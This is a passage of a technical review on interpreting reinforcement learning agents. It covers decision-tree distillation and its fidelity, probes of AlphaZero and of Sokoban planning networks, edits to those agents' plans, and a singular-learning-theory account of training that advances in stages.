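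*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) found that a surrogate's fidelity did not always match how well it played Atari games. The paper extends SILVER, a 2025 method that estimates how much each input contributes to the agent's choice and groups states with similar contributions. The extended version picks states on the borders between groups, queries the agent there and fits a surrogate to the actions it chooses. In MsPacman, a logistic regression (which scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs) had a fidelity of 82.9% but played poorly. In RoadRunner, a tree with a fidelity of only 54.7% outplayed the original agent.

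The MsPacman copy reproduced about five moves in six, so it may describe the agent's routine movement fairly well. But either it missed moves that the score depends on, or its mistakes led it into situations where it no longer matched the agent. Either way, its formula leaves out something that made the agent play well. The RoadRunner tree chose a different action from the original agent in nearly half of the states, so its high score isn't evidence that the agent follows the same rules. Some of the differences may be harmless, because the game has 18 joystick actions and several can have the same effect. An investigator would have to merge equivalent actions before judging how much of the agent's strategy the tree had captured.

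These surrogates learned from only 36 border states in MsPacman and 153 in RoadRunner. A follow-up, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), trained surrogates on every state the agents visited. The trees then matched the returns of two MsPacman agents almost exactly, and the tree for the same type of RoadRunner agent as before kept 98.9% of the original's return. But the extra data did not remove the mismatch between fidelity and return in every case. For one agent in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently, a tree with 78.0% fidelity earned 45.6% of the original's return, while a logistic regression with 73.0% fidelity earned 198.4%.

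Two of the Atari agents in the follow-up took the same action in every state. A tree with a single leaf copies such an agent perfectly and fully describes its strategy, but copying these agents doesn't test the method.

Reporting where the tree and the original network disagree is more informative than giving a single percentage. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) reports this for teams of simulated drones that hunt for three targets on a grid. The trees disagreed with the networks in 2.1% of states. Of these disagreements, 68% were in crowded areas and only 7% were in states where a collision was close. Consistent with this, the trees and the networks had nearly the same estimated chance of a collision (0.3% and 0.2%), but the trees were less likely to capture all three targets (43.8%, compared with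 48.2% for the networks).

### How large a readable copy gets

The drone trees had about 1,800 internal nodes each, with at most 15 questions between the top of the tree and an action. A person can follow any one decision, but to find the strategy they would have to work out what hundreds of branches have in common. Lowering the limit from 15 questions to 10 reduced fidelity from 97.9% to 91.2%. Raising it to 20 increased fidelity to 98.3%, but the tree then had about 4,200 internal nodes. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read only the parts that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes. This makes sense for a safety check, but a strategy may be spread over many parts of the tree.

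Pruning starts with a large tree and removes branches. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) compares three ways of choosing which to remove. Two use only the tree and its training data. One of these limits the depth, and the other stops splitting a group of states once most of them share an action. The third method removes the branches that the policy uses least, then replays the game and restores them if the reward falls too far. This check is necessary because a rarely used branch can be vital, like the one for the door in the maze, where the agent spends only one step in each episode.

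The third method did best in most of their environments. In a version of LunarLander, the tree started with 1,024 leaves and earned 89.8% of the original policy's reward. It earned 52.4% when cut to 116 leaves, but 78.4% when cut to 32. Rewards varied so much between episodes that part of this recovery may be chance. A reader might well accept the lower reward in exchange for a tree that fits on one page. But the check measures only reward, not fidelity, so a cut that changes the strategy passes if the new strategy scores as well. Ringer and Tokic also measured readability only by the number of leaves and didn't test whether people understood the smaller trees better.

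*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) takes the opposite approach, starting with a single linear formula for the whole game and adding more where they are needed. It uses the original agent's critic, which estimates Q, to find states where the formula's action has a low value. Those states get new formulas, and each formula applies to the states nearest to its centre. In LunarLander, this took about 56 formulas on average and gave a return of 154.8. Choosing the new centres at random took 152 formulas and gave a slightly higher return of 160.8, close to the original's 161.8. In BipedalWalker, a harder task, about 117 formulas gave a return of 226.0, well short of the original's 313.0. The method selects states by low value rather than by how much value the formula's action loses, so it may also add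 formulas in states where every action is bad.

On an easy task, the result is short enough to put into words. In MountainCar, a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill on the right. One copy had three formulas, and the one for the valley floor was:

force = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567

Here x is the car's position and v its velocity. At x = −0.5, a stationary car gets a force of −0.64 (left), while a car moving right at 0.03 gets +0.55 (right). A second formula turns the car round on the left-hand slope, and a third applies full force on the way up the right-hand one. The strategy is to back up the left slope to get a run-up. With more inputs, the formulas stay simple but the regions become hard to describe. BipedalWalker has 24 inputs, and describing a region as "nearer to this centre than to any other" tells a reader little.

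Readability also depends on which variables a tree tests. Qian and Zhao's trees test conditions such as whether feature 12 is above 14,173, where feature 12 is one of 16 numbers that a neural network computed from the screen. Nobody knows what it stands for, so a short tree of such tests is no easier to interpret than a long one. Farooq and Iqbal's trees use quantities a person can understand, such as the distance to the nearest target. These quantities also made the copies more accurate than using the drones' raw observations alone, which gave a fidelity of only 78.2%.

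The terms used in a copy can even determine whether it captures a strategy or just a route. Garrido-Merchán distilled an agent that fetches a key and opens a door on an 8 × 8 grid into nine rules about objects and their relations, written in the programming language Prolog. The same rules worked on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids, with average returns of 0.947 and 0.988. Decision trees that used the coordinates of squares did as well on the original grid but scored zero on the others. A rule like "go towards the key" still makes sense in a larger room, unlike "go left at column 5". This advantage disappears when there are no objects to refer to. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, rules of this kind scored worse than ordinary decision trees in all 15 repetitions.

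### When the copy plays better

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained an agent to prevent overloads on a simulated power grid by changing how lines connect at substations. They distilled it into a decision tree with 100 leaves, which matched the agent's most likely action in 78.3% of test states. In 100 new episodes, the tree earned 23.3% more reward than the agent and kept the grid running for the full three weeks 59 times, compared with 37 for the agent.

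They suggest several reasons for the tree's gain over the agent. The agent hadn't finished learning and chose its actions partly at random, whereas the tree always picks the same action in the same state. Running the agent without the randomness would show how much of the gain comes from removing it. The tree also trained only on states where at least one line was above 85% of its limit, so it didn't use branches on quiet periods.

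Scrambling one input at a time showed that the agent relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on which elements were connected to which busbar. An operator who read the tree would learn a good way to run this grid but would be wrong about what drove the agent's actions. This would matter if the line loads changed while the connections stayed the same, because the tree and the agent might then act differently.

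A copy explains an agent to the extent that it predicts what the agent will do, including its mistakes. A copy that plays better than the agent must act differently in some states that affect the outcome, and in those states it replaces the agent's policy instead of explaining it. Garrido-Merchán does this deliberately, using a program that edits the distilled rules and keeps each edit that raises the return. The edited rules were optimal in every repetition, whether the original agent had trained fully or had been cut short. They therefore can't show what the agent with less training had failed to learn, though the unedited copies could, at least in principle.

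People who want a strategy to use themselves may prefer the copied rules to the original policy, and a method called AI-Interpret produces flowcharts meant for teaching. For anyone studying the agent, the differences between the rules and the original policy provide a list of states to test. Those tests need to be run on the original, as Bastani and colleagues' work shows. They used a logic solver to check whether a 31-node tree could ever lose a simplified game of Pong, and found a case in which the paddle swings back and forth near the edge and may miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault, so an investigator who had read only the tree would have wrongly attributed it to the agent.

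### Copies of successive checkpoints

These copies each describe an agent at one point in training. Distilling each checkpoint could help to date the parts of a strategy separately, which the success rate alone can't do. A tree from the maze agent's checkpoint at 2.3 million steps, just before its success rate jumped, might already send the agent to the key but have no sensible branch for what to do with it. In that case, the agent learned to fetch the key before 2.3 million steps and learned only later to take it to the door.

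No published study seems to have distilled a series of checkpoints to find out when a strategy appeared. Garrido-Merchán came close by training some agents fully and stopping others early, but he compared them by their returns. Elashkin and Grumberg compared three checkpoints of their taxi agent, but they used queries about individual states rather than copies of the policy.

Trees are unstable. When two questions separate the actions almost equally well, a small change in the data can swap them, and the whole tree then looks different although the policy has hardly changed. It would be safer to distil only the final agent and measure how often each earlier checkpoint agrees with each branch of that tree. The test states would have to be the same for every checkpoint and include some in which the agent starts with the key, because an early checkpoint would rarely get the key by itself. This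 would show when the agent learned the strategies it still had at the end of training. Finding strategies that it learned and later dropped would still require a separate tree for each checkpoint.

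## Looking inside the network at successive checkpoints

An investigator with the saved checkpoints can also skip the copies and examine what each network computes when choosing a move. Every layer of a network turns its input into a new list of numbers, called activations. If the investigator can tell from the activations at training step 64,000 whether the king is in danger, but not from those at step 16,000, the network learned to work this out between those steps.

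### Reading a concept with a probe

A probe is a simple model that predicts a chosen concept from a layer's activations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) defines a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a chess position. The number can be a yes-or-no value, such as whether the player still has both bishops, or a score, such as how freely the player's pieces can move compared with the opponent's.

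For a score, the probe is a weighted sum:

g(z) = w·z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Each layer of AlphaZero's network has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations, so a probe has 16,384 weights to set. With that much freedom, it could match its training positions by coincidence. The fitting procedure therefore minimises the average squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights (and a similar one on b):

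(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

Here cₙ is the true value of the concept in position n, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An activation gets a nonzero weight only if this reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. Most weights therefore end up at exactly zero, so such probes are called sparse. The penalty also keeps the probe simple. A more powerful model could compute king safety itself from the positions of the pieces, and its success would then reveal little about AlphaZero.

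The probe's score comes from positions that played no part in the fitting:

r² = 1 − Σ (c − g)² / Σ (c − c̄)²

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average, c̄, scores 0. Suppose the true values in three positions are 1, 2 and 3, and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5, and the squared distances of the true values from their average add up to 2, so r² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing also scores 0.

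A high probe score means little without a comparison. The network computes its activations from the board, so they cannot contain information about the position that the board lacks, but the network can put that information into a form that a weighted sum can extract. To test whether it had done so, McGrath and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the raw input.

In the maze, if one of the input numbers records whether the agent has the key, a probe can read this from the input, so finding it again in a later layer doesn't show that the network computed it. The length of the shortest route to the key depends on how all the walls fit together. If a probe can predict that length from the third layer but not from the input, the network has done part of the calculation. McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to random numbers to check that the method fails when there is nothing to find.

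### What, when and where

One probe gives a score for one concept in one layer at one checkpoint. Repeating this for every layer and a series of checkpoints produces a grid of scores by layer and training step. McGrath and colleagues drew one such grid for each concept and called it a what-when-where plot. The training step at which the scores begin to rise shows when the concept became readable, and the layers with high scores show where.

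They took the positions from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of human games. They trained most probes on about 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000. Because they used the same positions for every checkpoint, any change in the score had to come from a change in the network. If the positions had come from each checkpoint's own games, the scores might have changed simply because early checkpoints play wild chess. However, human games may contain few of the positions that AlphaZero reaches in self-play.

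Ninety-three of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores positions by rules its programmers wrote. They include material (the total value of the pieces), mobility, king safety and threats. McGrath and colleagues added 116 concepts that are more specific, such as forks, pins and whether the opponent is threatening checkmate.

Researchers can use the same kind of grid to look for goals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes probes of a transformer that had learned to predict goal-directed behaviour in a small grid world. The training data did not label the agents' subgoals, but the probes could partly decode them from the deeper layers. Probe accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the network.

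### The order in which AlphaZero learned chess

AlphaZero's network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. When AlphaZero plays, a search program uses both to look ahead, but McGrath and colleagues mainly studied the network by itself. The network trained for a million steps, and they had a checkpoint for every thousand steps.

Stockfish's overall score for a position was barely readable for the first 16,000 training steps. By 64,000 steps, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers, and it levelled off at about 128,000. Many other concepts started becoming more readable at around 32,000 steps.

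To find out which concepts affected AlphaZero's judgement, McGrath and colleagues turned the method around and predicted the network's estimate of the result, v, from the concepts:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function squeezes the sum into the range from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Fitting this formula at each checkpoint gives each concept a weight that shows how closely the network's estimate followed it at that time. The weight on material became noticeable at 16,000 steps, and the weights on king safety, mobility and threats followed from 32,000 steps, only about 3% of the way through training. The weight on control of space rose later still and stayed small. These weights show which concepts the estimate moved with, but the network may not have based its estimate on them.

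Games between checkpoints support this order. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, looked at 100 games from each of three pairings before seeing the other results. He found that the checkpoint at 16,000 steps lost material because it evaluated exchanges poorly. The checkpoint at 32,000 steps evaluated exchanges well but underestimated attacks on the king. By 128,000 steps, the network was much better at predicting which attacks would succeed.

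Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, McGrath and colleagues played 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quiet ones for each pair of checkpoints. Training from 32,000 to 64,000 steps raised AlphaZero's Elo rating by 365 points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Training from 64,000 to 128,000 steps raised it by 152 and 123. Both gains were larger in the tactical openings, as Kramnik expected, but the differences were small, and they treat them as circumstantial evidence.

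The change in opening play was much more abrupt. For the first 25,000 steps, the network gave roughly equal probabilities to all 20 possible first moves. It then adopted 1. e4, in which White advances the king's pawn two squares, within about 10,000 steps. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability of four standard replies to that move rose from 20% to 80%. After 1. e4 e5, the network quickly took up two second moves for White, 2. d4 and 2. Nf3, then dropped 2. d4 almost as quickly.

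These dates are specific to one training set-up, in which the latest version of the network took over playing the training games every 1,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues point out that the change in the openings would have come at a different time if these updates had been more or less frequent.

The plots also show that some concepts are easiest to read partway through the network. In well-trained checkpoints, threats and the difference in piece counts are easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read later, so a researcher who probed only the last layer would miss them. The network may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. The score for mate threats, by contrast, rises from layer to layer, which suggests that the network itself looks at least one move ahead.

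Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a chess transformer trained by sequence prediction instead of self-play. Their probes identified human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They also tried the probes on Chess960, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions. The accuracy of their best type of probe fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. They conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns. But the probes were also trained on standard positions, so some of the drop may come from the probes rather than the model.

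### What happened again in other runs

A second training run of AlphaZero produced very similar what-when-where plots, so the network learned the concepts at similar times in both runs. Its choice of moves was less consistent. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black's two main replies on the third move are a6 and Nf6, the Berlin defence. Of the four runs that McGrath and colleagues compared, two ended up preferring a6, with probabilities of 89.2% and 85.8%, and two preferred the Berlin defence, with 92.8% and 88.9%. The replies are about equally good, so chance early in training could easily determine which one a network prefers. A claim that a certain reward produces a certain strategy therefore needs evidence from several runs, especially if another strategy would earn about as much.

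McGrath and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely players spread their first moves. Entropy is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, when all 20 possible moves are equally likely, and 0 when players always make the same move. AlphaZero started at 4.32 bits and fell to between 2.76 and 3.02 in three runs. Among human players, entropy rose from 0.33 bits in games before 1800, when nearly everyone opened with 1. e4, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century.

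Part of the contrast arises because an untrained network has no preferences to broaden. The human figure for the early period also rests on only 135 games. But the Berlin defence shows a difference that does not depend on these figures. Human experts long considered it slightly worse than a6, whereas the AlphaZero runs that came to prefer it did so soon after learning the basics. AlphaZero's progress looks more like that of a beginner, who also learns the values of the pieces first, than like the history of the game.

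### Testing whether the agent can use a concept

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined probes with tests of play to study an AlphaZero agent for Hex. Two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, here 9 × 9, and the first to build an unbroken chain between their two edges wins. One basic pattern is the bridge, in which either of two empty cells would connect two of a player's pieces. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other.

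For each of nine patterns, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered. They fitted probes at every layer of the network for 21 checkpoints. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys the geometry of the game. They subtracted the accuracy of probes on the rearranged boards from the accuracy on the real ones.

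To test whether the agent could use a pattern, the researchers built 100 boards on which it would lose unless it made the right replies. By the end of training, it could use all the patterns that help a player connect. It was worse at avoiding dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, and wasted moves on them in a quarter of the tests. The probes were also less accurate for dead cells. A wasted move doesn't change the result when the game is already decided, so learning this concept would have earned the agent little extra reward.

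The agent began to pass the tests about halfway through training, and for most patterns this happened before the probes began to improve. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search program finds the winning replies first and the network then learns the pattern by imitating the search. If so, probes would give too late a date for when the agent as a whole learned a pattern. But the order may depend on how they defined the start of improvement, which was the first rise of 5% above the baseline on each measure. A 5% rise in games won may be easier to achieve than a 5% rise in a probe's accuracy.

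A general habit of blocking might also have been enough to pass the tests, because on every board the agent had to stop an opponent who was about to win. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the agent did better with some patterns than with others. They did not test whether the information that the probes detected led the agent to the right reply.

### Readable information may be unused

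The main objection to probes is that a network can contain readable information that plays no part in its choice of move. In the maze, the input shows whether the door is open, so a probe could probably read this from the early layers of any agent, including one that goes for every loose key whether or not the door is open. A probe may also respond to something that merely accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues accept that their probes can show only correlation.

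The natural test of whether a network uses a concept is to change the concept on the board and see whether the move changes, but chess concepts are hard to change separately. If a queen is shielding its king from a rook, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. The alternative is to change the network's activations directly, but the altered activations may be unlike any that the network normally produces, and the network may then simply malfunction.

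*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of test on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The agent has no built-in model of the game and no search program. Its network has three layers with memory and runs through them all three times (three "ticks") before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, arranged like the board.

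Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent that plans might record what will happen at each square. They therefore probed for the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers took them from the rest of each recorded episode.

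Each probe received only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer and had 160 weights, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle by itself. It still did far better than a probe given the raw input. Adding the eight surrounding squares made little difference, which suggests that the agent stores each part of its plan at the square it applies to. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, most of the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

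Several of these routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In examples where the researchers put a new wall across a planned route, the agent switched to another. When they removed a wall to open up a shorter route, it sometimes kept to the old one.

### Editing the plan

To find out whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. A probe has a separate list of 32 weights, wₖ, for each possible answer k. Adding this list to the numbers stored at a square pushes the network towards representing that answer there:

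g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added "never" at the squares along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the agent had to choose its own route, and in another 200 it had to choose a route for a box. For comparison, the researchers made the same edits with random weights of about the same size.

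| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe's weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe's weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, though their success rates varied widely from one set of weights to the next. Simply disturbing the network can evidently steer it away from the short route. Edits using the probe's weights succeeded much more often in every case except the box's route in the first layer, where the advantage was smaller.

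Edits could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Without edits, the agent pushed the first box onto its target, which blocked the corridor, and it failed every level. Some edits that marked the corridor mouth as a square to walk through, or the box as one to push aside, led the agent to solve levels of this kind. This is good evidence that the plans are real, because random damage is much less likely to make an agent solve puzzles it otherwise fails.

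### When planning appeared

The agent could solve most of these corridor levels without edits if the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first, which gave the network more time to compute. In a related set of levels, it solved at least half of those with 2-square corridors without extra steps, but needed three extra steps to do the same with 14-square corridors. An agent that extends its plan square by square would show this pattern.

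Bush and colleagues could therefore use behaviour as well as probes to find when the agent learned to plan. They took a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million of 250 million training steps. At each checkpoint, they fitted new probes and counted how many more levels, out of 1,000, the agent solved when given five steps to think. Probe performance and the number of extra levels solved rose together, and the agent benefited reliably from thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

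Many things improve together early in training, so this link is weaker evidence than the edits. The probes' scores may also have risen partly because the agent became more consistent, since the correct answers came from each checkpoint's own play and erratic play is harder to predict. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by using fixed positions and concepts that do not depend on what the agent does. Editing the plans of early checkpoints would test the link more directly, since it could show when the agent began to follow its plans.

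Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues' *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained a similar agent for longer and measured the benefit of thinking time throughout. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps. It grew slightly until 200 million, then levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The paper speculates that the agent was learning when to take extra time without being forced to.

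There is good evidence that the agent does take extra time to plan. At the start of some levels, it walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Probes show that its plans are worse than usual when it starts to circle and improve faster while it circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent wait six steps first, about 75% of the early circling disappeared. An unfinished plan therefore seems to trigger the circling, so the trigger would not appear in any list of features on the board. In recorded play, the circling looks like dithering, much like the wandering that Sequeira and colleagues attributed to indecision in their StarCraft agent.

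### A dispute over how to edit

Taufeeque and colleagues agree that the agent stores a plan and that the plan guides its moves. Their probe predicted where boxes would go with at least 90% accuracy up to 50 steps ahead. But they criticise Bush and colleagues for testing their edits on simple handmade levels, and for an imprecise method of editing. Adding a fixed list of weights changes the network by the same amount whether it already represents the desired answer strongly or not at all. Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest change that raises the probe's output to a chosen level, α:

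h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the list of activations and p is the probe's weights for the desired direction. If the probe's output is already at α, the edit adds nothing. The researchers also set the outputs for the other directions to zero. They report that edits visibly affect standard hard levels only with this more careful method.

They tested it on 24,000 cases from such levels. Edits to the plan for a box changed the agent's actions as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many failures involved pushes that would have left the box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any direction worked without trapping the box. For the agent's own route, the two figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%, whereas Bush and colleagues had succeeded more than 90% of the time.

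Differences between the tests probably explain much of this gap. Bush and colleagues offered the agent a second route that also solved the level, and they kept editing several squares until it took that route. Taufeeque and colleagues asked for a different move at one square in the middle of an ordinary puzzle, where there may have been no good reason to go that way. The plan for the boxes passes both tests, but the evidence that the agent follows a separate plan for its own steps comes mainly from Bush and colleagues' easier test.

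In a follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the probes were also partly responsible, because they had given some of their weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for each square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the network and could read parts of the plan directly from 59 of them. For example, one channel has high values on the squares from which a box will move right. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% using the probe. For boxes, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%.

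The follow-up also explains how the agent chooses between routes. At each tick, the network extends partial routes by a few squares from the boxes and from the targets. When a route hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it. If two routes compete for a box, the stronger one suppresses the other. These findings support Bush and colleagues, who had inferred from watching the arrows that the agent plans from both ends. In the earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues had doubted, with low confidence, that the agent compares alternative plans.

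The agent usually takes the shorter route because shorter routes join up first. The stored values do not reflect a route's length, even though each step reduces the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Someone who had only seen it play ordinary levels would reasonably have concluded that it compares distances, because the rule it follows gives the same result in most levels.

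### Concepts nobody thought to name

Every probe tests for a concept that a person has defined. McGrath and colleagues tested for more than 200, and Bush and colleagues for two suited to Sokoban, a puzzle about moving boxes around a grid. If AlphaZero had based its moves on an idea that chess players have no word for, the plots would not have shown it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) makes the related criticism that studies finding look-ahead in Sokoban and chess networks use methods specific to one task.

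A low score is also ambiguous, because the network may lack the concept or may store it in a form the probe can't decode. Concepts about pawns scored poorly in AlphaZero, possibly because the board has too many pawns for a sparse probe to capture them all. No score clearly separates absent concepts from present ones, so here too the choice of threshold affects the date at which a concept appears to have been learned.

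McGrath and colleagues also tried to analyze the network without named concepts, by breaking down each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns. They could interpret some of these, such as one in the third layer that counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained, and later researchers took up the search for new chess concepts there. Even in the Sokoban agent, which has only 1.29 million weights, Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

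## A theory of why behaviours arrive in stages

Checkpoints can show when a jump happened, such as AlphaZero's sudden adoption of 1. e4, but they don't explain why an agent's play stays the same for so long and then changes so fast. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation that extends singular learning theory to agents that learn from rewards. Sumio Watanabe originally developed the theory for models that learn to fit data. It is called "singular" because many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same behaviour.

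### Regret against complexity

The theory describes an idealised learner that never commits to one policy. Instead, it gives a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as it sees more trajectories. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. After n trajectories, the probability of a setting w is proportional to

prior(w) × exp(−n Gₙ(w))

Here prior(w) is the probability at the start, and Gₙ(w) is the policy's regret estimated from the n trajectories. The trajectories can come from other policies, such as earlier versions of the agent. The estimate then gives more weight to trajectories that the policy being evaluated would have been more likely to produce.

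Since no single setting has more than a tiny probability, it is more useful to compare regions of similar settings. A region's share of the probability depends on the lowest regret in it and on how many of its settings do almost as well. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the second factor. The volume of settings whose regret is within ε of the lowest shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ. If λ is 2, making ε ten times smaller leaves a hundredth of the volume. If λ is 12, it leaves a trillionth, so the weights must be set very precisely for the policy to work. Elliott and colleagues use λ as their measure of a policy's complexity. A weight that can change without affecting play adds nothing to λ, so λ differs from the number of weights.

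As n grows, the posterior tolerates less and less extra regret, and only settings within about 1/n of the lowest keep much probability. Their volume is roughly n to the power −λ. Multiplying this by exp(−nG), where G is the region's lowest regret, and taking minus the logarithm gives the region's free energy:

F ≈ nG + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability. The regret term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only in proportion to log n, so complexity matters most early on.

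### When the complex policy takes over

Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.30 and a coefficient of 2, and a complex one has a regret of 0.10 and a coefficient of 12. Their free energies are 0.30n + 2 log n and 0.10n + 12 log n, using natural logarithms. They are equal when 0.20n = 10 log n, which happens at an n of about 282. (The equation has another solution near n = 1, but the formula holds only for large n.)

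| n | Free energy, simple policy | Free energy, complex policy | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.2 | 65.3 | 200 billion to 1 for the simple policy |
| 270 | 92.2 | 94.2 | 7 to 1 for the simple policy |
| 282 | 95.9 | 95.9 | Even |
| 300 | 101.4 | 98.4 | 19 to 1 for the complex policy |
| 400 | 132.0 | 111.9 | 500 million to 1 for the complex policy |

The odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy, so a small change in n around 282 reverses them. Elliott and colleagues call this a Bayesian phase transition. The odds in the table leave out smaller terms in the free energy, including the effect of the prior, which can delay a transition or remove it.

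The crossover also depends on how much the complex policy reduces regret. If the reduction were only 0.02 instead of 0.20, the simple policy would keep its lead until n reached about 4,170. This could help explain why agents learn the wrong goal when few training levels distinguish it from the right one, since the right goal then reduces regret only slightly.

A third policy may form an intermediate stage. If it has a regret of 0.20 and a coefficient of 4, it has the highest posterior probability from an n of about 90 to about 497. If its coefficient is 10 instead, it never has the highest probability, and the posterior moves directly from the simple policy to the complex one.

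### Three phases in a small grid

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an open 11 × 11 grid and gets a reward of 1 for reaching it, discounted by the time it takes. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training episodes and in a random position in the rest. (A figure caption puts the corner's share at about a third, but the stated setting gives 40%.) The grid has only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

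Training typically went through three phases:

- In phase 1, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
- In phase 2, it heads for the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if the cheese lies on a shortest route there.
- In phase 3, it takes a shortest route to the cheese.

The regret and the estimated complexity both stayed roughly level within each phase. Between phases, the regret fell sharply while the estimated complexity jumped.

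The complexity estimates come from 25 runs that differed only in their random seeds. They averaged 28 in phase 1, 126 in phase 2 and 329 in phase 3, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for these runs to make both transitions as common as possible, and 23 runs showed all three phases.

They also studied the timing of the phases in 12 settings, which combined four shares of random cheese positions (40% to 70%) with three discount factors (0.97, 0.98 and 0.99). Each setting had 14 or 15 runs. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 60% or 70% random positions, all the agents skipped phase 2. With 0.98 and 70%, some of them skipped it. A few runs had an extra phase in which the mouse played perfectly on only one side of the cheese.

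The theory allows a phase to be skipped, as the example with the third policy shows. But this makes the theory harder to test, unless researchers first measure each policy's regret and complexity and calculate whether it should appear as a phase.

### What n counts

In the formula, n is the number of trajectories the ideal learner has taken into account. A training step normally uses a whole batch of trajectories, so n is not the number of steps. Elliott and colleagues multiply the number of steps by the batch size to match the two processes, but they do not claim that this conversion is exact.

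A rough calculation shows that the formula can be far off. In the main setting, a mouse in phase 2 misses the cheese in about 42% of episodes, which lowers its average return by about 0.37. With the estimated complexities of 126 and 329, the formula predicts the change from phase 2 to phase 3 at about 4,600 trajectories. Each training step used 9,600 trajectories, so the change should have come during the first step. But in the run that Elliott and colleagues use as their illustration, the mouse had still not reached phase 3 after 2,000 steps, or about 19 million trajectories.

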